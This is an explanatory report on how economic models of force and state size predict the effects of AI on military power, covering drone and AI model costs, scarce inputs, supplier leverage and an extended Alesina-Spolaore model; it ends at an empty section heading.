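# What economies-of-scale models of force predict when AI makes military power cheap to scale

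## What economic models of force and state size try to explain

Economic models of force treat the ability to use violence as something people produce at a cost, much as they produce steel or electricity. Since the 1950s, economists and economic historians have used such models to explain why some periods have large states and others small ones, why some rivalries last for centuries while others end in conquest, and why most territories end up with one government in charge of armed force. Most of these scholars use the term "state", but the broader term "polity" covers any political unit that governs people and can use force, from a city-state to an empire.

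Artificial intelligence matters to these models because it changes the costs. Each additional guided drone or running copy of an AI model is getting cheaper, while a frontier system (an AI model or AI-enabled weapon at the leading edge of capability) is getting more expensive to develop. These changes could lead to a single dominant power, a world in which existing governments are harder to dislodge, or one in which small polities can survive on their own, and costs alone do not determine which.

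### Fixed, marginal and average cost

Suppose a polity must spend 100 to design a drone and equip a factory, and then 1 for every drone it builds. The 100 is a fixed cost, which the polity pays once however many drones it builds. The 1 is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units. Ten drones cost 110, or 11 each, and a thousand cost 1,100, or 1.10 each.

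When average cost falls like this as quantity rises, economists say there are economies of scale. In the example, average cost cannot drop below 1, and most of the fall happens at low quantities. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a producer's average cost is close to the lowest attainable. If "close" means within 10 percent, the minimum efficient scale here is 1,000 drones.

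Now change one number at a time.

| Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Average cost at 10 units | Average cost at 1,000 units | Minimum efficient scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 11 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 10.10 | 0.20 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 101 | 2 | 10,000 |

Lowering the cost of building each drone and raising the cost of designing it both widen the gap in cost per drone between large and small polities. After either change, a polity that builds ten drones pays about fifty times as much per drone as one that builds a thousand, up from ten times as much. The gap depends on the ratio of fixed to marginal cost, and both changes raise that ratio.

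When only the marginal cost falls, the small polity's ten drones cost 101 instead of 110, so it spends slightly less in total even as it falls further behind in cost per unit. If ten drones are enough to deter an invasion, the lower total may matter more than the wider gap. The example also assumes that every polity pays the fixed cost itself. A polity that buys finished drones abroad, or runs a copy of a model that someone else trained, avoids at least part of that cost, depending on what the seller can charge.

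Writers on war also use "economies of scale" to mean an advantage of size in combat rather than in production. *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"* (1993) defines them as present when increasing all of an army's inputs by some percentage raises its destructive capability by a larger percentage. In this account, ancient and medieval armies had no such advantage, and it arrived with firearms, which let more than the front ranks fight. Once every soldier can fire on every enemy soldier, capability grows with the square of an army's size, so doubling the army quadruples its capability. A state might well have one kind of advantage without the other. For example, drones could become cheaper per unit as production grows but gain no extra effectiveness from flying together.

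Cheaper soldiers and weapons can make it more expensive to stay militarily competitive if success comes to require many more of them. In the late medieval period, infantry displaced the mounted knight, whose armour and horse cost, by some calculations, the labour of roughly 500 commoners. As the political scientist Hendrik Spruyt points out in *War, Trade, and State Formation* (2007), a foot soldier cost much less to equip, but armies needed so many more of them that total spending rose. Rulers had to tax more heavily or conquer more territory to pay for it.

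### Where the idea came from

The idea of force as an industry owes most to Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice. Lane saw governments as sellers of protection, which their subjects must pay for whether or not they want it. The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, illustrates this with a prince who collects 75 in taxes, spends 50 on holding off enemies and keeping subjects in line, and keeps the remaining 25 as what Lane called tribute. Lane thought that competition generally raised costs, since rival protectors spend money fighting one another, and that the industry therefore tended towards monopoly.

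The size of a monopoly on force depends on the technology. In a natural monopoly, one producer can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Frederic Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, applied the term to territory. In much of medieval Europe, governing more than a province brought disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly keep even one province unless its army was strong enough to conquer a kingdom. For the atomic age, Lane suggested that there was "perhaps no natural monopoly smaller than the whole world". Several nuclear powers have since coexisted for decades, so the number of surviving states can't be inferred from the most powerful weapon alone.

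Two economists then made the size of states their central question. Richard Bean's *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) tries to explain the rise of national states in Europe. In Tilly's summary, Bean weighs economies of scale in producing effective force against diseconomies of scale in command and control, and argues that better cannon in the fifteenth century shifted the balance towards larger armies and centralised governments. Tilly objects that artillery sieges of fortified cities became usual only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that new fortifications soon made the guns less effective. He therefore rejects Bean's timing but keeps the underlying logic, because different kinds of army do differ greatly in cost and in the control they give.

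*A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (David Friedman, 1977) explains borders through revenue instead of weapons. If territory goes to whichever nation values it most as a source of income, borders will settle where they maximise the joint revenue of all rulers, net of collection costs. Taxes on trade then favour large nations, while taxes on land favour small ones. An account based on military technology alone is therefore incomplete, since a polity's size also depends on what it can tax.

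Jack Hirshleifer, also an economist, proposed a general theory of conflict that covers lawsuits, strikes and crime as well as war. People can produce things or fight over what others have produced, and *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer 2000) argues that fighting has its own technology, which economists can study as they study production.

### Three families of model

Out of this work come three families of model, and they answer different questions.

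Size-of-states models try to explain how large polities become. In the standard version, which Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore developed in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, size depends on a trade-off between economies of scale and the drawbacks of diversity. In a larger population, more taxpayers share the bill for defence, courts and other public goods, which one citizen can enjoy without leaving less for others, but people disagree more about what the government should do. Spolaore (2009) surveys the field in *National Borders, Conflict and Peace* and infers that a more dangerous world favours larger and more centralised unions because protection matters more, while a safer world allows them to break up.

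The evidence for the scale half of this trade-off is surprisingly thin, at least for defence. In a review of Alesina and Spolaore's *The Size of Nations* for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, Friedman noted that larger countries showed no statistically significant saving per head on defence, but did show one on schooling, where economies of scale are much less plausible. He also observed that a country that can buy security cheaply may buy more of it, so spending figures are a poor test of the theory. The historical record also fits the theory poorly. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), which covers every European state between 1100 and 1790, finds that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. Rich cities could hire soldiers and buy guns despite their small populations and areas. Fifteenth-century Venice, for example, had 60 percent more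 revenue than France.

Contest models take the rivals as given and predict who wins. They use a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's force into its chance of winning or its share of what is fought over. In the simplest version, which Spolaore uses, a polity with twice its neighbour's weapons gets two-thirds of the land between them. Decisiveness is how strongly an advantage in force translates into an advantage in outcome. When it is high, the same two-to-one lead brings far more than two-thirds, and the winner can put the gains into the next round. Hirshleifer concluded that one side probably ends up in charge in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low. An earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1995), *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, adds that rivalry can last without a ruler only if each contestant's income also stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Contest models also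 cover the advantages of mass in combat. Jimmy Teng (2012), in *Military Competition and Size and Composition of Economy and Government*, calls decisiveness the "mass factor" and has it rise when a larger force can more easily overwhelm a smaller one.

Natural-monopoly models predict how many producers survive, but applying them requires first specifying what those producers make. Tilly criticized Lane for conflating the cost of producing the means of violence with the cost of using them to protect people. The two can have quite different cost curves. Designing a frontier system might be so expensive that one developer could supply the whole world most cheaply, while patrolling a border or policing a city still takes local people and equipment. There could then be a single producer of weapons and many separate users.

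These models are also better at predicting how many states will survive than which ones. Spruyt asks why so few warlords displaced weak kings if subjects only wanted the most efficient protector. Dynasties were durable well before kings had overwhelming force, so something other than scale was protecting existing rulers.

### Three possible outcomes

In the first outcome, one dominant actor can impose its will by force on all the others, even if they combine against it. It need not annex anyone, so flags, parliaments and borders could all remain in place. An actor is dominant if nobody could refuse a demand it was prepared to enforce.

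The claim that incumbents grow stronger is about how often states and rulers are replaced. An incumbent is a state, or the group ruling it, that already holds power when the technology arrives. Incumbents grow stronger if few newcomers can enter the competition and existing rulers become harder to remove, whether by invasion, coup, revolt or secession. This can happen without any change in the number of polities or their average size.

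Small polities become more viable when the minimum size at which a polity can keep its independence against a hostile neighbour falls. Such a polity needs only denial, the ability to stop an attacker from taking or holding its territory, even if it cannot conquer in return. The number of small states is a bad measure of this viability because some of them survive on a larger country's guarantee. Spolaore gives the example of the United States, which provides defence for smaller members of NATO, so their survival is weak evidence of how they would fare alone.

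Dominance and the viability of small polities exclude each other almost by definition, because an actor is not dominant if a small polity can hold out against it. Incumbents could grow stronger in either case. The largest military power of the day might use its lead to become both dominant and impossible to dislodge. Or cheap defensive weapons might secure a hundred small states against their neighbours while cheap surveillance and armed drones secure each government against its own people, leaving both borders and regimes fixed.

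Tilly's account of what states do helps to explain why these outcomes can occur separately. "War making" eliminates or neutralises rivals outside a territory, and "state making" does the same to rivals inside it. A technology can help with one without helping with the other. It follows that a newcomer could also become dominant by overtaking every established power, without incumbents getting stronger, and that small polities could multiply by seceding from incumbents and so weakening them.

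### Who counts as an actor

The word "actor" is meant to leave open who holds the force. According to Tilly, the users of violence in early European state-making ranged from bandits and pirates, through tax collectors, regional lords and professional soldiers, to kings, and the line between legitimate and illegitimate force took a long time to become clear.

A bloc can count as a single actor if its members pool their force. Spolaore models three equal states, two of which promise not to attack each other but still face the third separately. Both cut their military spending by more than half. Each then has half the weapons of the third state, which takes two-thirds of the land it disputes with each of them. Although the pact weakens both states militarily, it leaves them better off, because they save more on weapons than they lose in territory. The models should count a bloc that only keeps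 the peace among its members as several actors.

A firm may also be a dominant actor. Governments have often bought force from private suppliers, and if only one company could build a frontier system, it would have a monopoly on production. But it would be a dominant actor only if it, rather than the government of the territory where it operates, decided where that force was used.

Even when the actor is a state, a particular person or group controls it. Lane distinguished protection businesses owned by their citizens, by a single monarch and by their own managers, and expected them to behave differently even with identical costs. Citizens would hold down both the expense and the tribute, a monarch would maximise the tribute, and managers would inflate their own wages. The controlling group has rarely been able to rule without help. Tilly writes that no European monarch could govern anything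 larger than a small city-state with the royal army alone, and that every government before the French Revolution relied on local magnates who were also potential rivals. Weapons that require fewer people's cooperation would reduce that dependence, and the models could then have to describe the costs and ambitions of a small group within a state.

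## What AI makes cheap in war and what it makes expensive

A drone strike has at least four costs: the weapon, the people who operate it, the computing that runs any AI model involved, and the earlier work of developing that model. One of these costs can fall every year while another rises beyond what a polity can afford.

### Weapons

Cheap precise weapons, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls "precise mass", are low-cost guided drones and munitions that armies use in large numbers. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, put its price at $20,000 to $50,000. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2, and in 2026 advertised a goal of up to 1,000 a day. The United States reverse-engineered the Shahed to make LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System),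 which took eighteen months to get through the Pentagon's purchasing process. The Pentagon at first paid about $30,000 for each one, according to a Reuters report on FBC News.

First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera, are smaller and cheaper. The US Army's plans indicate what a rich buyer expects to pay for small drones in general. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 of them over two years (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). That is roughly $2,900 each, although contract prices may differ.

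| Weapon | Approximate unit price | Output or planned purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Small US Army drone | $2,900 | 340,000 over two years (planned) |
| Shahed-136 | $20,000 to $50,000 | Up to 1,000 a day (Russia's goal for the Geran-2) |
| LUCAS | $30,000, before a rise in satellite fees | Current capacity unclear |
| Coyote interceptor | $125,000 | |
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 600 in 2025; 2,000 a year sought by 2027 |

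Shooting these drones down usually costs more than building them. A Patriot interceptor costs over a hundred times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, and even the relatively inexpensive Coyote costs more than three times as much. The defender may still come out ahead, because the interceptor may save a radar or a power station worth far more than $4 million. Supply may constrain defenders more than price. If Russia met its goal, it would build more Geran-2s in a day than Lockheed Martin built Patriot interceptors in all of 2025. In March 2026, Ukraine offered to supply interceptor drones, which would remove most of the price gap if each cost about as much as the drone it destroyed.

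In October 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of buying hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, and Hegseth wants roughly $50 billion more as a one-time investment in autonomous and robotic systems. Deliveries to the Middle East have been far smaller. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), which reprints a Department of War announcement, lists just over 1,300 one-way attack drones, about 100 sea drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems for US forces there this year, at a total cost of about $782 million.

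Weapons that are cheap individually can still be very expensive in total, as infantry were for late medieval rulers. A thousand Geran-2s a day, at the Shahed's price, would cost between $7 billion and $18 billion a year. Hegseth's one-time $50 billion resembles a fixed cost. If all of it were spent on capacity to build drones, which is unlikely, it would add $50,000 to the cost of each drone in a run of one million, more than the original price of a LUCAS. In a run of ten million, it would add $5,000.

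### Operators

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade overran Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi using armed ground robots and aerial drones, with no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) describes how soldiers piloted the machines from elsewhere, so the robots spared lives but did not necessarily reduce the labour needed for the attack.

When each drone needs a pilot, wages are a small part of the cost, but the number of pilots can still limit how many drones an army flies. If a pilot costs an army $100 a day and flies ten one-way drones in that time, labour adds $10 to each, which is trivial next to $2,900. But to fly 10,000 drones a day, the army has to find and train 1,000 pilots, and replace those it loses.

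Software that can finish an attack unaided would loosen that constraint, and it doesn't need to be large. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military already deploys models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models (the kind behind chatbots). These small models run on small Nvidia computers that are roughly fourteen times less powerful than a high-end data-centre chip. Running this kind of AI mostly costs the army the price of one modest computer for each drone.

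An onboard model can also replace part of the radio link. Most drones need a constant connection to their pilot. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that they have turned to fibre-optic cables, which limit how far and how freely a drone can move. Both have also fielded fully autonomous drones, but Severini thinks full autonomy has only just begun to affect strategy.

How much a robot is worth depends on how scarce people are. Ukraine has less than a third of Russia's population, so even a robot that fights worse than a soldier may be worth buying if it saves a worker or a conscript. Severini expects Russia, which can still mobilise large reserves and has trouble getting advanced electronics, to choose soldiers over robots more often. Two countries facing the same prices could therefore automate to very different degrees.

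### Running a model and building one

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

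The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by a factor of about 75 a year, and the rate slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium, which competition and better technology then reduce.

Other methods give slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) builds a price index for the whole market instead of following the cheapest model at each level. It finds that quality-adjusted prices per token (the small unit of text by which companies sell AI) fell by about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. The margin of error is wide. All of the decline came from better models entering at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, and the index did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu also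 tried to price completed tasks, since a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more if it needs more of them to finish a job. That test could not establish any decline, but its data were thin and covered few of the cheapest models.

The right price measure for an army depends on what it is buying. If the task stays the same, such as recognising a tank in a photograph, the army can buy the cheapest model that does it well enough, and Epoch AI's method fits better. Benchmark scores are still an imperfect guide to performance on blurred images of camouflaged vehicles, though. If the army needs to outdo an opponent, perhaps by finding software flaws first, it may need the best model on the market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years between 2020 and 2026, while the price of flagship models followed no clear downward trend.

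Developing those flagship models keeps getting more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. The two rates are roughly consistent, because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, and five divided by 1.5 is a little over three. Du puts the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, at $340 million. If costs kept rising at Epoch AI's rate, a comparable leading model two years later would cost about $4 billion to train.

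The facilities cost more than any single training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending pays for serving customers, so the total overstates the fixed cost of developing a model. Still, a government that wanted its own frontier developer would have to secure computing on roughly this scale before it had a model to run.

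The two trends hold at once because they concern different products. The 13-fold fall applies to a level of capability that somebody has already reached, which developers then deliver for less with smaller models, more efficient software and better chips. The leading companies use many of the same improvements, but spend more each year to reach a level nobody has reached before. Suppose a frontier training run costs $100 million today and a particular task costs $1. After two years at Epoch AI's rates, a new frontier run costs more than $1.2 billion, and the old task costs about $0.006.

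Those two numbers are the marginal cost of one product and the fixed cost of another. The cheap task runs on an older or smaller model, while the expensive training run produces a new one that may be costly to use at first. For frontier systems, the rise in fixed cost is well documented, but the fall in marginal cost is much less so. For older capabilities, both costs can be low. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model for $5.4 million, one sixty-third of the cost of GPT-4.5, and Du attributes the gap to a design that needed far less computing. The comparison exaggerates the saving because the two models weren't equally capable. Polities can often avoid even that expense by using an open model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

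Copying a model takes almost no effort, but each running copy occupies chips and memory, so the supply of both limits the number of copies even when running them is cheap. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents (copies working on tasks on their own) at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. A polity that owns few chips could therefore run one copy of almost any model and still be heavily outnumbered.

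### Inputs that stay scarce

Military force can still be expensive when weapons and AI models are cheap. Economists use a production function to describe how inputs turn into output. *The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) argues that more computing and better algorithms are not enough to produce more military power. When AI makes prediction cheaper, it raises the value of what prediction must be combined with, especially data and judgement. A model that predicts where enemy vehicles will be is useful only to a commander who has recent observations to give it and can decide which vehicles are worth attacking.

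Economists call inputs like these complements. In the extreme case, the scarcest one determines the output. An army with 1,000 drones, enough pilots to fly 600 and communications for 300 can fly only 300, and halving the price of drones would not let it fly any more. Real armies are more flexible, because an onboard computer can replace a pilot or a radio link, but the example shows why cheaper drones can stop adding to an army's power well before their price reaches zero.

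The American budget request includes $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, of which $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems. If those systems were free and nothing else changed, the total would fall by less than a third. The rest would go on defences against drones ($14.4 billion), moving supplies under attack ($13.5 billion), software and systems that let drones work together ($4.5 billion), and institutional systems and personnel ($4.3 billion).

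Some of the scarce data has to come from close observation of a particular enemy. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun, which is meant for training a model to pick out the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Better general-purpose models don't supply pictures of a rival's newest ship. But once someone has collected and labelled the pictures, every drone can use the resulting model, so collecting the data is a fixed cost. A small polity could probably bear that cost, at least for its immediate neighbours' weapons.

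Organisation and experience, including the knowledge of how to fight with or against a weapon, seem harder to copy than hardware. During the war with Iran in 2026, the United States asked Ukraine for help with air defence because Ukraine had spent years shooting down tens of thousands of Shahed drones. The United States was richer and had advanced technology, but it lacked that experience. By contrast, it could copy the Shahed's design for its own LUCAS drone in a relatively short time.

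Lindsay makes two claims about judgement, and the first may stay true for longer than the second. The first is that people must still decide what is worth killing and dying for, which will remain true as long as people set a polity's aims, however capable the software becomes. The second is that coordinating forces under fire is so difficult that AI will probably add to the confusion. Severini is more optimistic, noting that machines exchange precise information almost instantly and that automated command centres can process more of it than any person could. Neither measures the effect. Jamming gives Lindsay some support, because an enemy will attack the connections this coordination needs. But planning and logistics can take place far from the front, where AI's advantages are easier to use.

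Physical inputs remain scarce. Every attack drone needs a warhead, and cheaper computing does not lower the price of explosives. More accurate guidance can reduce the number of warheads an army needs for each target, but an army that attacks many more targets may still use more explosives. Factories and their production lines also take time to build. The Pentagon is trying to shorten that process. Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, reports a $9 million contract for the California company Machina to prove that it can build LUCAS drones with robots at remote locations. If portable factories work, they could lower the minimum efficient scale of making airframes, although engines, electronics and explosives would probably still come from elsewhere.

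Chips matter most for building frontier AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses the company's own chips has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in semiconductor supply. If a state of China's size struggles to secure enough advanced chips, most others are unlikely to be able to build a frontier system alone. A small model on a drone needs much less computing power, so the same shortage could stop a polity from training the best models but still leave it able to guide thousands of weapons.

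### When one supplier sets the price

A scarce input is most expensive when only one company sells it. LUCAS drones in the Iran war used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. Within weeks of the first American strikes, SpaceX executives told the Pentagon it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026). SpaceX wanted to charge its rate for aircraft. Pentagon officials objected that the $25,000 was a monthly fee, while a one-way drone uses the connection for minutes or hours. But the Pentagon was stepping up its strikes and ultimately agreed to pay, which almost doubled the cost of each LUCAS.

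In *Musk says U.S. military suicide drones used Starlink*, Brodkin writes that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the Reuters report wrong and said the military had violated the company's rules by using Starlink on the drones. Reuters based its account on two sources and on Pentagon documents it had reviewed. In either version, a private company was setting the terms on which the Pentagon could use a weapon it had already bought.

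The episode shows how what is mainly a fixed cost for the seller can become a marginal cost for the buyer. A satellite network costs a great deal to build and launch, but connecting one more drone costs very little. Because SpaceX charges by the terminal, the buyer's marginal cost can rise even if nothing has become harder to produce. The same is true of AI models that companies rent out, and competition can change the price just as abruptly. Du notes that in early 2025, when DeepSeek entered the market for models that reason at length before answering, it charged 55 cents per million tokens, while OpenAI had been charging $15.

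A sole supplier can also limit the quantity. In October 2026 Ukraine said that SpaceX had restricted its "military-grade" service, hampering both drone strikes and air defences, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026). Later that month, NV's *Musk could force Ukraine to pay $25,000 a month for Starshield* (2026) relayed a warning in The Atlantic that Ukraine might face the same fee as the Pentagon. Such a fee could be worse for a small polity than a high fixed cost. It might build drones at home for a few thousand dollars each, then have to pay a foreign company several times that to connect each one.

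Suppliers don't have complete control either. *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026) describes a report that Iran's military was using Starlink during the war. SpaceX could deactivate the terminals in Iran, but dissidents and ordinary Iranians rely on them to get around the government's internet controls.

Software can create a similar dependence without satellites. Project Maven, a planning and targeting system that the US military used in the Iran war, began as a $70 million contract and, Severini reports, has grown into a $1.5 billion programme. Google left it in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over much of the work. Once officers have built their routines around such a system, it becomes hard to modify or replace without the people who wrote it, so each year of use strengthens the supplier's negotiating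 position.

Buyers can protect themselves by paying for alternatives before they need them. The Pentagon says it is looking for competitors to Starlink. A second network would limit what SpaceX could charge, but somebody would first have to pay the fixed cost of another set of satellites.

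## The size-of-states model when frontier military AI is a fixed cost

If every country had to pay for its own frontier AI developer, citizens of small countries would each pay far more than citizens of large ones, which would give them a reason to merge with their neighbours. How strong that reason is depends on what else determines the size of a country. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 2000) derives a formula for the number of countries from the trade-off between economies of scale and diversity.

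### Countries on a line

In the size-of-states model, the world's people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1. A country is a stretch of that line with one government, which voters place at the midpoint. Distance on the line represents both physical distance and difference of opinion, so people near a border live far from the capital and also dislike more of what the government does. Each unit of distance lowers a citizen's welfare by g. A government costs K however many people it serves, and everyone in a country pays the same tax.

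In the model, foreign threats arise when people from different countries meet by chance. Any two people in the world are equally likely to meet, and each pair has resources worth 2e to divide. Compatriots always take e each, and so do foreigners unless a conflict breaks out between them, which happens with probability p. In a conflict, they divide the resources in proportion to their countries' defence spending. "Conflict" is meant broadly and includes a powerful country getting its way in trade talks.

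Each country raises its defence spending until another unit would cost its taxpayers more than it would win them. If all countries have the same size s, measured as a fraction of the world's population, spending per head comes to

(1 − s)pe/2.

Spending rises with p and e because conflicts are then more frequent or more valuable to win. It falls with s because 1 − s is the chance that a person meets a foreigner, so a world state would spend nothing. For the world as a whole, the spending is wasted because every country arms equally and everyone ends up with the same e they would have had without weapons.

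In a world of many countries, size saves very little on this part of defence spending. If 200 equal countries merged into 100, the chance of meeting a foreigner would drop from 99.5 to 99 percent, and defence spending per head would fall by only half a percent. This may be one reason Friedman found no statistically significant saving on defence in larger countries.

To find the number of countries, N, suppose that voters consider adding one more. Each citizen's share of the cost of government is NK, so it rises by K. Defence spending per head rises by pe/(2N(N+1)), because more of the people each citizen meets are now foreigners. In return, governments move closer to their citizens, which is worth g/(2N(N+1)) to the median voter, the one whose preference decides a majority vote. Voters want the extra country if the gain exceeds the two costs. The number of countries therefore settles at the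 whole number closest to

√((g − pe)/2K).

The formula subtracts pe from g because the effects of both shrink at the same rate as N grows. Each further division brings governments closer to their citizens by a smaller amount and adds a smaller amount to defence spending. K is in the denominator because every additional country needs another government. The square root arises because each division costs the same K but achieves less than the last.

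### Adding the cost of frontier systems

Alesina and Spolaore's model has no separate cost for advanced weapons. This report adds a fixed cost, Φ, that every country must pay for frontier systems, whatever its size. K + Φ then replaces K, so the number of countries becomes √((g − pe)/2(K + Φ)).

Suppose that g is 100 and pe is 20, so g − pe is 80. With K at 0.1 and no frontier systems, the formula gives 20 countries. Adding frontier systems with Φ at 0.3 raises the total fixed cost to 0.4 and reduces the number of countries to 10. These values are invented, but they show how a higher fixed cost creates pressure to merge.

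| Average cost per person | 20 countries, no Φ | 20 countries with Φ | 10 countries with Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and frontier systems | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Other defence spending | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Distance from government | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Total | 12.75 | 18.75 | 15.5 |

If borders stay where they are, the new cost adds 6 to everyone's bill. Merging countries recovers about half of that, mostly because half as many pay for frontier systems, but people then live under governments they like less.

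Because of the square root, the fixed cost has to quadruple to halve the number of countries. It would have to grow about 20,000-fold to reduce 200 countries to one. A rising fixed cost alone therefore leads to larger states, but not plausibly to a single world state.

Falling marginal costs have no effect on borders in this model. Alesina and Spolaore (1996), in *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, note that their results still hold if part of the cost of government grows with population. Each person pays the same for that part wherever the borders run, so it doesn't affect the choice of borders. Cheaper drones don't affect it either, because if every country can buy twice as many for the same money, two countries that spend equally still have equal forces, and neither has a reason to change its budget. This result requires a dollar of defence spending to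 be equally productive everywhere, which the 1996 paper assumes.

The next table holds g and e at 100 and varies p to show how strongly the danger of conflict affects the number of countries.

| Probability of conflict, p | Countries if fixed cost is 0.1 | Countries if fixed cost is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 |

Changing p makes little difference when it is already low, but when p is high enough that pe is close to g, raising it further can eliminate many countries. If AI both added a large fixed cost and made governments much more willing to use force, the number of countries in this example would fall from 20 to 5.

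Alesina and Spolaore, writing after the Cold War, were interested in the reverse case, a fall in p. Countries then break up, which adds borders and creates new opportunities for conflict. If the world starts with a few large countries, the total number of conflicts and defence spending per head can rise even though p has fallen.

The model also covers regions that secede without permission. People near the border have the most to gain, since a new capital would be much closer, but they would have to pay for their own government and army. In simulations, the largest country that can avoid secession gets larger as p rises. Φ should also raise this maximum size, because a breakaway region would have to pay it alone. Φ may do more to hold existing countries together than to reduce their number through mergers, since a merger in the model takes only a vote, while real governments seldom agree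 to their own abolition.

### Who could afford it

All the countries in the formula are the same size, so Φ burdens each equally. Real economies differ in size by a factor of thousands. On Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre that lasts five years costs about $8.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the cost of American nuclear forces at $946 billion over ten years. Much of that pays for operating particular missiles, submarines and bombers. The $72 billion for modernising weapons laboratories and the $79 billion for command and early-warning systems are closer to a fixed cost, and together come to about $15 billion a year.

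| Annual cost as a share of GDP | $30 trillion economy (roughly the United States) | $500 billion economy (roughly Norway) | $6 billion economy (roughly Fiji) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre, $8.5 billion | 0.03% | 1.7% | 140% |
| Nuclear laboratories and command systems, $15 billion | 0.05% | 3% | 250% |
| All US nuclear forces, $95 billion | 0.3% | 19% | 1,600% |

The data centre would be a very small expense for the largest economy. The middling one could afford it, but it would cost about as much as many countries of that size spend on their entire armed forces. The tiny one couldn't pay for it even if it spent nothing on anything else, and merging with a few neighbours of its own size would not help much.

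But a leading power's spending is a poor guide to what other countries need. North Korea built nuclear weapons with an economy far smaller than Norway's. The relevant Φ is the cost of a system good enough to protect a given polity, and for some polities an open model a year behind the frontier may be good enough.

### Doing without

The extension assumes that every country pays Φ, but a country might instead accept a weaker position. Suppose frontier systems make each unit of defence spending twice as effective, and one country doesn't buy them while the others keep their spending unchanged. Its best response is to cut its defence budget by about 17 percent. In conflicts it then gets 29 percent of the contested resources instead of half. If frontier systems make spending four times as effective, it does best to disarm completely and concede everything in dispute.

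In this model, a country that disarms completely loses no more than its defence budget. In a conflict between equals, each side wins half the contested resources but has spent half of that gain on weapons, so the net benefit of having an army equals the defence budget. No country would therefore pay for frontier systems if Φ exceeded its existing defence budget, however effective those systems were. In the earlier example with 20 countries, each has a defence budget of 0.475 and faces a Φ of 0.3, so paying is worthwhile only if frontier systems make spending at least 1.94 times as effective.

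By this rule, a country with a GDP of $500 billion that spends 2 percent of it on defence, or $10 billion a year, might buy the data centre but would not buy the nuclear laboratories and command systems, and Fiji would buy neither. The number of countries need not fall if enough of them choose not to buy.

The rule depends on the model's assumption that a defeated country loses only what is in dispute and keeps its independence, its borders and the rest of its income. If the winner could annex it, the loss would be far larger than a defence budget, and many more countries would be willing to pay Φ or to merge. Whether small countries can do without frontier systems therefore depends on what stronger countries are able and willing to do to them.

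### Sharing the cost through alliances and purchases

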